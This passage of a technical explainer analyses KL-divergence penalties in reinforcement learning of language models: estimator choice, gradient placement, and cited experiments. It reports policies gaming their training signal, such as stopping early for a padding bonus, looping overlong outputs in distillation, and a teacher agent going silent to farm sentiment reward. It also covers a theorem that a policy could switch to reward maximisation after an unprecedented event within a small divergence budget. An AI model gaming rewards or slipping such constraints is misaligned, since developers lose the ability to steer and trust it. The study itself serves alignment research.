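Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared placements under a different mismatch, the one in asynchronous RL, where responses come from a policy several updates old. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 and a β of 0.005. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and unstable with K1 in the loss. Runs with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems gave the same pattern.

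The sign analysis predicts this result, but the result isn't strong confirmation because runs without a KL penalty were also unstable. K1 in the loss may simply have failed to restrain the policy. Shah and colleagues didn't measure whether the policy gained from a negative estimate.

### How a bonus can grow when the penalty is in the reward

The TRL trainer that the FAQ describes puts the penalty in the reward. Its update should therefore oppose or ignore the blocked-EOS bonus, yet von Werra reported that a policy exploited it. This could happen indirectly.

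One way the policy can learn to exploit the penalty is through earlier tokens. The return credited to a token includes all later rewards, so training can favour a token that leads to a larger bonus further on. Padding is the clearest case, because a shorter response gets more padding. In the earlier padding example, ending a response ten tokens sooner adds 6.9 to the return. The policy samples the EOS token that ends the response, so ordinary RL can reinforce it. An accurate baseline doesn't prevent this, because the bonus depends on whether the policy stops or continues.

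This route requires a difference between the policy and the reference policy, but the two start out identical, so every log-ratio is initially zero. A small difference is enough, since a log-ratio of −0.1 on each of 40 padding tokens adds 0.4 to the return. Such a difference could arise by accident, because all positions share the model's weights and training on the real tokens can change the probabilities at the padding positions.

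If the code also trains on the padding tokens, their positive reward tends to make them more likely, which shrinks the gap. If the code includes padding in the reward but not in the update, this correction doesn't happen, and the policy can keep getting the bonus by stopping early.

The policy can exploit a blocked EOS in much the same way through its choice of earlier tokens. Suppose one opening leads to ten blocked steps where the policy gives EOS a probability of 0.5 and the reference policy gives it 0.3, while another opening leads to steps where the two policies agree. The first opening earns a bonus of 0.34 at β = 0.1, so training favours it. A reward model that prefers short answers could create the initial gap if it made EOS more likely after the minimum length and that change carried over to earlier positions. This is a plausible but untested explanation for von Werra's report.

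Probability can also shift to tokens that the code never samples. When the update lowers one token's logit, the softmax spreads the lost probability over all the others, including blocked ones. If the average advantage at a blocked step is Ā, the EOS logit moves in proportion to −e · Ā. This is zero with an exact baseline, but if the critic overestimates the return, Ā is negative and EOS becomes more likely, even though the bonus did not contribute to the update. With e = 0.05 and Ā = −0.5, the push on the EOS logit is +0.025, five times the push from K1 in the loss at β = 0.1.

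Under plain sampling, the same error in the baseline would do no harm on average, because the policy would sometimes sample EOS and lower its logit too. When the code blocks EOS, those corrections never happen. The effect limits itself, since a growing bonus raises returns above the critic's predictions and makes the advantage positive again. But once the critic's predictions match the higher returns, nothing pushes the EOS probability back to its earlier value. I expect this to cause a slow drift rather than the steady climb that K1 in the loss produces.

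*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) gives direct evidence that training barely corrects tokens the policy doesn't sample. The paper describes distilling a post-trained Qwen3-4B into the base version of Qwen3-1.7B. The two models share a vocabulary but prefer different end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens. The teacher gave the student's usual EOS token a low probability, so the student received a negative signal whenever it used that token, and the token's probability under the student fell from about 0.8 to near zero. The student gave the teacher's preferred token a probability of about 10^−11, so it almost never sampled that token and had little chance to learn to use it. The student's responses grew until many reached the length limit.

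Letting the sampling code stop on either token barely helped, but adding the two tokens' probabilities together in the training signal largely solved the problem. No false bonus was involved in this experiment, but a per-token log-ratio still rapidly destroyed a basic skill while barely changing a rarely sampled alternative.

### The adaptive coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues didn't always fix β in advance. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β after each measurement:

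error = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

The controller raises β when the KL estimate is above its target and lowers β when the estimate is below it. A negative estimate gives an error below −1, which the controller clips to −0.2, so β falls by 2% per update. If the estimate stays negative, β halves after 34 updates and falls to a tenth of its original value after 114.

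When the measured KL is below 80% of the target, the controller cuts β by 2% at each update. This shrinks the false bonus from a negative average log-ratio, because the bonus is proportional to β. To keep the bonus constant, a policy would have to make its average log-ratio 2% more negative at every update. But the cut also weakens the penalty's real restraint at every other token, leaving the policy freer to exploit errors in the reward model. Nor does the cut reveal the problem, since the small positive KL values normal at the start of training produce the same 2% cut.

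If the negative contribution persists, the controller effectively enlarges the KL budget. Twenty blocked steps with a log-ratio of −4.55 each contribute a total of −91 nats. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats in one experiment. With that target, the policy could accumulate 99 nats elsewhere in the response before the measured total reached 8 and the controller began to raise β.

Developers rarely use this controller now. According to Lambert, recipes that keep the penalty have gone back to a small fixed β, and TRL's developers deleted their version of the controller in a rewrite of the library. A fixed β still restrains other tokens, but it leaves any false bonus at full strength.

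### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to deliberately create a false bonus and compare how fast a policy finds it with how fast it learns the task. The closest evidence comes from on-policy distillation, where the log-ratio is the main training signal and the student gets no separate reward for correct answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, found two ways students raised their scores while their accuracy fell. Some wrote longer and longer responses, which diluted an unfavourable average over more tokens. Others wrote a safe opening that the teacher rated highly, then stopped before the difficult reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that the log-ratio, unlike a reward for the final answer, is unbounded and not tied to correctness. Capping the log-ratio or compressing its large values eliminated both behaviours, which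 supports the idea that unbounded token rewards are easy to exploit. However, these students gained from the way the code averaged over length, not from a sampling mismatch.

The loss can also look normal while this happens. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-4B into the base version of Qwen3-1.7B for 100 rounds of sampling. The loss converged as smoothly as in a successful run with other models. By the end, however, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition. The teacher's figures were 2.1% and zero. Before training began, the teacher's signal already favoured the student's overlong, repetitive responses, and training amplified them. The student still learned something about the task, as its accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%. Leaving responses that hit the limit out of training reduced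 the problem and raised average accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

Two other papers report similar failures. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student's entropy surged and then collapsed almost to zero, which lowered the measured KL without teaching the student to reason like the teacher. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes a case study of a student that kept repeating words such as "wait" after reaching an answer, while the teacher still gave those tokens high probabilities. These experiments show that a policy can find shortcuts in a dense log-ratio signal, but not that it finds them faster than it would learn a competing task, because there was no separate task reward.

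A small change to a toy experiment by Jin and colleagues would test the false bonus directly. Their student assigns probabilities to 80 tokens but samples only from the ten most likely, as in top-k sampling. The score uses the student's probabilities rescaled over those ten tokens, so sampling and scoring match. Scoring with the full probabilities would create the mismatch, and adding a task reward would make it possible to compare learning speeds. The sign analysis predicts that K1 in the loss would make the bonus grow until the top ten tokens were barely ahead of the rest, while K1 in the reward, without a baseline, would make it shrink.

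## What goes wrong when the KL estimate is sound but its gradient is not?

Correct sampling removes the false bonus, but the penalty may still not work. The two common ways of computing the gradient of the KL divergence from an estimate each omit a term, and whether the omission matters depends on the estimator.

### Three estimators of the same quantity

The names K1, K2 and K3 come from the blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), which explains why K2 is a good estimator despite its bias, and how to remove the bias while keeping the variance low. With r = π_ref/π for the sampled token, K1 is the log-ratio −log r, K2 is ½ · (log r)² and K3 is r − 1 − log r.

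K1's average is the KL divergence by definition. K3 adds r − 1, which averages to zero as long as the policy can produce everything the reference policy can, so K3 is unbiased too. This term reduces the noise because it is positive exactly when K1 is negative. K2 is biased, but its average is close to the KL divergence when the two policies are similar.

If a token has probability 0.2 under π_ref and 0.1 under π, and all other tokens are treated as a single alternative with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, the true KL divergence is 0.0367 nats.

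| Estimator | Value for the token | Value for the alternative | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −0.693 | +0.118 | 0.0367 | 0.243 |
| K2 | +0.240 | +0.007 | 0.0303 | 0.070 |
| K3 | +0.307 | +0.007 | 0.0367 | 0.090 |

K3 needs only about a seventh as many samples as K1 for the same precision. This advantage disappears when the policy rarely samples an output that the reference policy often produces, because r is enormous when that output does appear. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* by sampling from a narrow bell curve and estimating its KL divergence from a wide one. The true value was 1.134. In four runs of 10,000 samples each, K1 averaged between 1.126 and 1.135, while K3, which has infinite variance in this example, averaged between 0.66 and 0.98.

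K3 has finite variance for a language model with a finite vocabulary, but the practical problem is the same. If the reference policy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy gives it one in a million, that token adds 0.2 nats to K3's average. Nearly every batch will miss the token, and its K3 estimate will be 0.2 nats too low. K3 is also unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the policy itself. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source the result is still non-negative but estimates neither KL(π‖π_ref) nor KL(π_ref‖π).

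### The two parts of the gradient

The product rule gives the two parts of the gradient that Tang and Munos distinguish, one from the change in the estimate K and one from the change in how likely each response is:

∇E[K] = ∇ Σ π(y) · K(y) = E[∇K] + E[K · ∇log π]

Putting the KL penalty in the loss gives only the E[∇K] term of the gradient, and putting it in the reward gives only the E[K · ∇log π] term. Shah and colleagues note that using an unbiased estimator in both places recovers the correct gradient under exact sampling.

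K1 is a special case because ∇K1 is just ∇log π, which averages to zero. The other term is therefore the whole gradient:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π]

K1 in the reward gives exactly this. So does K2 in the loss, since the derivative of half a square is the log-ratio times ∇log π. The derivative of K3 is (1 − r) · ∇log π. The 1 averages out, and what remains is

−E[r · ∇log π] = −Σ π_ref(y) · ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

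Putting K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, which averages over the reference policy's text instead of the trained policy's. If K3 is in the reward, it gives the other term of the product rule, so this term equals the correct gradient minus the gradient from the loss.

(The usual names invite confusion. Most papers call KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse KL and KL(π_ref‖π) the forward KL, but Tang and Munos use "reverse" for KL(π_ref‖π).)

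The table shows what each placement does for a single draw under exact sampling. The last column is the average push on the example token's logit, as a multiple of β. The token's probability is below its reference value, so a correct penalty should raise the logit.

| Placement | Gradient of the penalty, on average | Push on the token |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref), correct | +0.073 |
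| K1 in the loss | Zero, no restraint | 0 |
| K2 in the loss | ∇KL(π‖π_ref), correct | +0.073 |
| K3 in the loss | ∇KL(π_ref‖π), arguments reversed | +0.100 |
| K3 in the reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | −0.027 |

An estimator's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its gradient is correct. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that K1 in the loss has the correct value but the wrong gradient, and the reverse is true of K2.

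Tang and Munos make the same point by multiplying the extra term in K3 by a constant c:

K = −log r + c · (r − 1)

The estimator K1 + c(K3 − K1) is unbiased for the KL divergence at every c, but its expected gradient when used as a loss is c · ∇KL(π_ref‖π). At c = 1 it is K3, and at c = 0 it is K1, which provides no restraint. With a negative c, it would push the policy away from the reference. The restraint in GRPO's penalty comes entirely from a term that Schulman added to reduce noise, and Tang and Munos call it "incidental".

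### One token, two directions

The example token shows why K3 fails in the reward. When the policy samples this token, K1 is −0.693. Subtracting a negative penalty raises the reward, so the update makes the token more likely and moves its probability back towards 0.2. K3 is +0.307 for the same token, so subtracting it lowers the reward and makes the token even less likely. A baseline doesn't change this, because the average penalty is only 0.037.

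The error grows as the token gets rarer. At π = 0.01, K3 is 16.0, so with β = 0.1 each occurrence of the token subtracts 1.6 from the reward, more than the one point a checker awards for a correct answer. The policy samples the token less often as π falls, but the average push on its logit still grows, from −0.027β at π = 0.1 to −0.158β at π = 0.01. The push approaches −0.2β as π goes to zero, so the logit keeps falling.

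K3 in the reward doesn't always push the wrong way. If the policy gave the token a probability of 0.3, above its reference probability of 0.2, the update would lower it towards 0.2. But in this two-token example, the update also lowers the token's probability when it is already below 0.2, so if noise or the task reward pushes it slightly below the reference, it will keep drifting down.

K3 in the loss has no such fault. It raises the example token even more strongly than the correct gradient does, and with no task reward it has the same optimum, π = π_ref. With a task reward the optimum changes. Tang and Munos give it as

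π_opt(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − reward(y))

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier two-response example, reversing the arguments raises the optimal probability of the rare, rewarded response from 0.45 to 0.59 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 it lowers that probability from more than 0.999 to 0.91, because KL(π_ref‖π) becomes very large if the policy almost abandons a response that the reference policy often gives.

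Liu and colleagues describe the same asymmetry through the number that multiplies ∇log π. When a token is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy, the correct multiplier is 2.3, but K3 in the loss gives 0.9 and can never exceed 1. When the token is a tenth as likely, the correct multiplier is −2.3 and K3 gives −9. Late in training, many sampled tokens are much more likely than under the reference policy, and K3 in the loss only weakly resists further increases, while an occasional token that has become much less likely can cause a very large update.

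### Why token-level losses miss later tokens

A response is a sequence of draws, and an early token affects which later positions the policy reaches. Tang and Munos derive the gradient of the KL divergence over whole responses:

E[Σ_t ∇log π(y_t) · Σ_(s≥t) log-ratio of y_s]

Each token affects its own log-ratio and all later ones. A loss that sums a separate penalty for each token keeps only each token's effect on its own log-ratio (the terms with s = t), even if each token's gradient is correct.

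Suppose both policies choose between two openings with equal probability. They agree on everything after the first opening, but differ by 5 nats over the rest of the response after the second. The KL divergence over whole responses is 2.5 nats, and the simplest way to reduce it is to use the second opening less. The full gradient pushes that opening's logit down by 1.25β. A token-level loss doesn't push that logit, because the two policies agree on the opening itself and the loss acts only on the tokens that follow.

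PPO-style code with K1 in the reward usually includes these later effects, because the return credited to a token includes future penalties. K2 in the loss includes them only if the code squares the log-ratio of the whole response. Liu and colleagues prove that K2 in the loss and K1 in the reward have the same gradient on average, but their proof treats the whole response as one action. The equivalence no longer holds if the code computes K2 for each token and adds the results, as token-level losses do.

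Another problem with using K3 in the loss is that its gradient for each token follows that of KL(π_ref‖π), but at positions the policy reached rather than those the reference policy would have reached. Tang and Munos conclude that, over whole responses, K3's gradient isn't even part of the gradient of any known divergence.

One experiment tested the difference by distilling a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one, with the KL divergence as the only objective. Using the K3 estimator in the loss did little to reduce the divergence. A correct token-level gradient reduced it, and the full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster, especially with a baseline to reduce noise.

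### Is a negative estimate a fault?

Some researchers avoid K1 because it can be negative. In *MDPO*, He, Renz and colleagues (2025) applied RL to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes. They worried that K1 "may artificially reward models for 'negative divergences'" and wanted an estimator that is never negative. Preliminary tests showed little difference between K2 and K3, so they chose K2 for its simplicity. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) says that K3's non-negativity helps stabilise training, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* lists negative values as a drawback of the plain sampled estimate.

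The worry is justified when a sampling mismatch creates a false bonus. Under exact sampling, though, K1's negative values help restore the probability of tokens that have become too rare. An estimator that is never negative can't do this in the reward, because it penalises a token for being too rare as well as for being too common. The update therefore favours tokens on which the two policies already agree. K2 has the same fault, since its value for the example token is +0.240.

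When the KL estimate is a term in the loss, its sign has no effect, because the code uses only its derivative. He and colleagues subtract the penalty inside a GRPO-like objective. If their code differentiates it there, as GRPO code normally does, K2 was a good choice for a different reason from the one they give. K1 would have failed to restrain their model, rather than rewarding it for negative estimates.

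The value and the gradient can come from different estimators. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes K3+, which combines K3's value with K2's derivative. The code differentiates K2 as usual and adds K3 minus K2 as a constant. The logged value is therefore unbiased and non-negative, and the update follows the correct token-level gradient.

### What happened in training

The easiest prediction to test is that K1 in the loss, under exact sampling, should behave like no penalty plus noise. Its update is the same as subtracting β from the advantage of every response. Liu and colleagues compare this to the reverse of subtracting a baseline, because it adds noise instead of removing it.

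When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained with GRPO on 7,300 mathematics problems, using a large KL coefficient (β = 0.5), the run with K1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from the run without a penalty. With a 7B model, the two runs matched at first, but then the K1 run suddenly drifted further from the reference policy, though its task performance remained broadly similar.

Liu and colleagues also compared K2 and K3 in the loss. Both restrained the policy, but K2 kept it closer to the reference policy and made its rewards vary less. With the 7B model, K3 sometimes achieved higher reward and accuracy early and midway through training. A more accurate gradient restrains the policy as intended, but this can lower reward.

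In a study published in December 2025, Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3 in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH training set, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The policy generated five responses to each prompt, and each response's baseline was the average reward of the other four.

| Configuration | Correct gradient? | Training on MATH |
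|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No | Unstable for some β |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. For Qwen, the paper's text lists β = 0.1 as stable, but a figure caption lists it as unstable. Shah and colleagues suggest that the zero-mean term adds enough variance to cause the instability. That is plausible at β = 1, where the term's effect is as large as that of a correct answer.

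They attribute the collapse with K3 in the reward to high bias and variance. Bias alone can't explain it, because K3 in the loss is also biased and trained stably. The direction of the bias, which follows from a derivation in their appendix, is a better explanation. K3 in the loss moves the policy towards the reference policy, though by a different measure of divergence. K3 in the reward includes a term that increases KL(π_ref‖π), which has no upper limit. The example token shows how this could make a policy lose words that the reference policy uses regularly. The experiments don't separate this effect from ordinary noise, which also becomes severe when a rare token can have a K3 value in the hundreds.

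Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable configurations after 250 training steps. For Qwen at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss by a relative average of 6.21% on two mathematics benchmarks and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%). The results therefore don't support a general rule that a correct gradient helps most outside the training domain.

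The results also don't establish that gradient bias caused the difference. As the two-response example showed, the same β doesn't restrain the policy equally in both configurations. Lower values of β generally led to better scores, so part of the gap may reflect how strongly each penalty held the policy back. Shah and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring the policy's entropy and KL(π_ref‖π), and concluded that neither directly explains the gap.

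A further experiment gives the gradient explanation some support. At β = 0.1, Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen with K1 in both the reward and the loss, and with K3 in both. These combinations have correct gradients, and both outperformed K3 in the loss alone. K3 in both did best on the science questions, although K3 in the reward alone had caused collapse.

In another test, Qwen3-4B learned to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs. K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward again tended to do harm, but training without a KL penalty gave the best result.

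The penalty was more useful in the asynchronous runs described earlier, where the responses came from an older policy. K3 in the loss stabilised training just as K1 in the reward did, while K3 in the reward was unstable, like K1 in the loss. On MATH, K1 in the reward again scored higher than K3 in the loss on every evaluation. None of the four configurations has an unbiased gradient in this setting, so the on-policy theory explains these results only loosely. (K1 in the loss can also push the policy away from the distribution that supplied the tokens, as the blocked-EOS example showed.)

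Tang and Munos found a much smaller difference when the policy stayed close to its starting point. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH and plotted its reward against its KL divergence from the reference policy. At β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar curves. When two policies are close, KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π) are nearly equal, so following the gradient of the wrong one does little harm. The choice matters more in distillation or long RL runs, where the policy moves further.

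### DeepSeek's correction

DeepSeek corrected K3 without moving it out of the loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies K3 by the importance ratio w = π/π_old, where π_old is the older policy that supplied the tokens. This ratio gives more weight to tokens that the current policy would produce more often, so at each position the weighted average equals the KL divergence of the current policy:

E_old[w · K3] = Σ π_old · (π/π_old) · K3 = Σ π · K3 = KL(π‖π_ref)

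The ratio also corrects the gradient, provided that the code differentiates w along with K3. The derivative of w is w · ∇log π, so the product rule gives

∇(w · K3) = w · [(r − 1 − log r) + (1 − r)] · ∇log π = w · (−log r) · ∇log π

The first term in the square brackets is the one K3 would give in the reward, and the second is the one it gives in the loss. They add up to K1, which for the example token is +0.307 − 1 = −0.693. This works even when π_old and π are identical, because the ratio then equals 1 but its derivative still supplies the missing term.

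*DeepSeek-V3.2* justifies the change on the grounds that ordinary K3 in the loss gives very large, unbounded weights to tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference policy. The resulting noisy updates accumulate and degrade later samples. If π_ref = 0.2 and π = 0.0002, the multiplier is −999 for ordinary K3 and −6.9 for the corrected version, before multiplying by the importance ratio. The report says that the unbiased gradient helps training converge stably, but its discussion of the correction includes no comparison with ordinary K3. DeepSeek also varied the strength of the penalty by domain and found that mathematics could benefit from a weak penalty or none.

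The correction applies to one token at a time, so it doesn't account for the different openings the older policy may have produced, or for a token's effect on later positions. Correcting for a whole response would require multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, and Shah and colleagues warn that this product has very high variance in long responses.

Ordinary K3 in the loss is still common. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a guide to practical problems in RL training, says that nearly every GRPO implementation gets this wrong. It recommends putting K1 in the reward until libraries adopt importance-weighted K3, and acknowledges that its own earlier runs used whatever KL code the library provided.

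### Exploitation or a different objective?

Under exact sampling, none of the gradient errors lets the penalty raise the policy's return the way a false bonus does, so in that sense the policy isn't exploiting the penalty.

With K3 in the reward, the update lowers the example token's probability from 0.1 to 0.01. This raises the average penalty from 0.037β to 0.181β, so the policy's return falls. An optimiser that followed the true derivative of the return would raise the probability instead. The update acts as though the policy were rewarded for increasing KL(π_ref‖π), although the return contains no such reward.

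For a single draw, using K3 in the loss correctly optimises a different objective, the task reward minus β · KL(π_ref‖π). A developer might reasonably choose this penalty on purpose, but Tang and Munos call its use in GRPO code a bug because the stated objective uses KL(π‖π_ref). For whole responses, the token-level update may not optimise any objective, since it need not be the gradient of a single function. Shah and colleagues warn that such updates may not settle near an optimum.

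With K1 in the loss, the KL penalty's expected gradient is zero, so on average the policy is optimised for the task reward alone. If the policy then finds responses that the reward model overvalues, it is exploiting the reward model, and the penalty fails to restrain it. Raising β won't help, because the penalty's expected gradient stays at zero while its noise grows.

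## How can a policy satisfy a correct KL penalty and still behave badly?

Even when the sampling, KL estimate and gradient are all correct, the penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, not how much harm the change does.

The minimum KL cost of a behaviour depends only on how often each policy shows it. If the reference policy shows it with probability p and the trained policy with probability q, then

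KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A policy that always shows a behaviour (q = 1) must have a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) nats from the reference policy, where p is the probability that the reference policy shows the behaviour. The divergence equals this minimum if the policy picks among the responses showing the behaviour in the same proportions as the reference policy. With a KL limit of 10 nats, a policy can therefore show a behaviour every time if the reference policy shows it at least once in e^10, or about 22,000, responses. The length of the behaviour doesn't enter the formula, so a long essay built on a false premise can require the same divergence as one wrong digit.

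### Where the policy spends its KL

The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the KL divergences at each token. A nat costs the same at every position, but its effect on the reward varies enormously. For a partial response s, define

V(s) = β · log E_ref[exp(r/β) | s]

where the average runs over the ways the reference policy might finish the response. V is a measure of how promising the text looks so far. Dividing the optimal policy's probabilities for two successive prefixes gives its log-ratio for the next token a:

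log π_opt(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s) = (V(s, a) − V(s))/β

The optimal policy therefore changes a token's probability only if that token changes the prospects for reward. Suppose one opening word has a probability of 0.05 under the reference policy and always leads to a reward of 1, while every other opening leads to 0. Always choosing that word gives a KL divergence of log 20, or 3.0 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, while the expected reward rises by 0.95. The policy can keep the reference policy's probabilities for the other 199 tokens of a 200-token response.

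Trained models show a similar pattern. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR on mathematics. One used DAPO, a relative of GRPO that has no KL penalty, and the other used SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained recipe. The DAPO version's predictions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 83% of token positions, and the SimpleRL version's at more than 98%. The differences were largest near the start of a response and rose again slightly near the end.

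The team then generated solutions to competition problems with the base model, but used the SimpleRL model's token wherever the two models disagreed strongly. Replacing an average of 38 tokens per response, under 4% of the text, raised accuracy from 8% to about 25%, the SimpleRL model's level. When the team instead put base-model tokens into the SimpleRL model's solutions, 29 tokens were enough to remove the gain. Where the models disagreed, the SimpleRL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time, so many of these changes probably added little to the KL divergence.

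The changes in these experiments were useful, but harmful changes can be just as sparse. DAPO produced the same concentration without a KL penalty, so the penalty can't be the only cause. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that most of the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their unaligned counterparts lay in the first few tokens. Concentration isn't inevitable, though, since *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a safety-training method whose KL stays high throughout the response.

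### A teacher that falls silent

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a policy could use a small KL budget to change its behaviour for an entire conversation. The agent played a teacher talking to a student. The base version of the language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more positive replies. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

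The agent was a small network that read Mixtral's internal activations and adjusted its next-token probabilities. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty with a fixed coefficient, but couldn't find a value that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and with a coefficient large enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They therefore gave it a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode. An extra output of the network determined what fraction of the remaining budget to use on the next token.

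After each token, the code subtracted that token's log-ratio from the remaining budget, so a negative log-ratio increased the budget. This increase was legitimate because the tokens were sampled from the same distribution that the code scored.

The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which the classifier rated as neutral, worth 0.5 points. Empty exchanges take few tokens, so many more fit into an episode. For example, if a normal exchange takes 50 tokens and an empty one takes 8, an episode has room for either five normal replies, worth at most 5 points, or 32 empty ones, worth 16.

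With 20 nats, the agent could reliably give empty replies and also switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more replies. Ten nats weren't enough to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but the agent used nearly the whole budget to shift towards empty replies and partly succeeded. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller one, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

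They then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. In every comparison, it usually preferred the teacher that RL had changed less.

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

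### Paying once for a new pattern

Silence added a lot to the KL divergence at first and then almost nothing. A language model continues the patterns in its context, so after several empty messages, Mixtral itself predicts another one. Suppose the reference policy gives an empty message a probability of 0.001 at the start, then 0.2, 0.7 and 0.95, and 0.99 from then on. If the teacher is always silent, its first four messages add 6.9, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.05 nats. The next twenty add only 0.2 nats altogether. The total is about 9.1 nats, three quarters of it from the first message.

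Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the longer conversation came after the switch. Halving the KL allowed per token might have been expected to make the teacher behave more like Mixtral, but it did not reduce the share of empty messages. They conclude that developers should think in terms of total KL rather than KL per token.

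They also doubt that real teachers behaved this way as often as Mixtral's probabilities suggest. Ten nats corresponds to one in 22,000 conversations, and they think it implausible that even that share of recorded conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but further than that from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict.

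The experiment used one task, a small trainable network and a reward that was easy to exploit. The behaviour it produced, a condescending silence, was far from catastrophic. But the result still isolates the problem well, because the code enforced the KL limit directly and the behaviour was clearly unwanted.

### The theorem on novel situations

Cohen and colleagues' theoretical argument starts from the gap between the model and the people it imitates. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but a model trained to imitate that person gives it a probability of 1%. The model is a good imitation, since KL(person‖model) is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the model has no KL penalty, yet KL(policy‖person) is infinite. Training a model to predict people keeps KL(person‖model) small, but this doesn't ensure that a policy close to the model is also close to the person.

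The theorem assumes an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical formalisation of learning by Occam's razor. This imitator considers every computer program that could be generating the person's actions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so simpler explanations count for more. The imitator updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the person.

Cohen and colleagues prove that after an unprecedented event, some policy can earn almost the maximum reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator below a limit. That limit depends on how simply the event and the reward can be described, not on how safely the person being imitated behaved or how long the policy runs.

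The proof adds an exception to every program the imitator considers:

1. Take any program that predicts the person's actions. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until event E happens, and then chooses actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe E, the reward function, a target value for the search for a good policy, and the search itself. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
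3. Until E happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of observation can change their relative weights.
4. When E happens, the imitator must therefore give a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to the person suddenly acting as a reward maximiser. A policy that does so pays at most Δ · log 2 nats for the rest of its existence.

If Δ is 30 bits, the KL divergence is at most 20.8 nats. (The paper's formula divides by log 2 where this derivation multiplies, so its limit is looser but still valid.) As with the silent teacher, switching to the new behaviour adds KL divergence, but continuing it adds little more. The policy can also save its KL budget by imitating the reference policy until a suitable event occurs.

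More training data barely helps. The imitator learns more about familiar situations, but the policy needs only one simple situation that has never occurred. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

The relevance of this result to real systems depends on how closely a language model resembles the ideal imitator. Solomonoff induction can't be computed, and Cohen and colleagues call their reliance on it the main limitation of the negative result. Nobody knows how many nats the switch would add to the KL divergence for a real model. The theorem also shows only that such a policy exists, not that training would find it. The experiment supports part of the argument, since RL found a simple, unhuman pattern that the base model continued readily. It doesn't test the claim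 that policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

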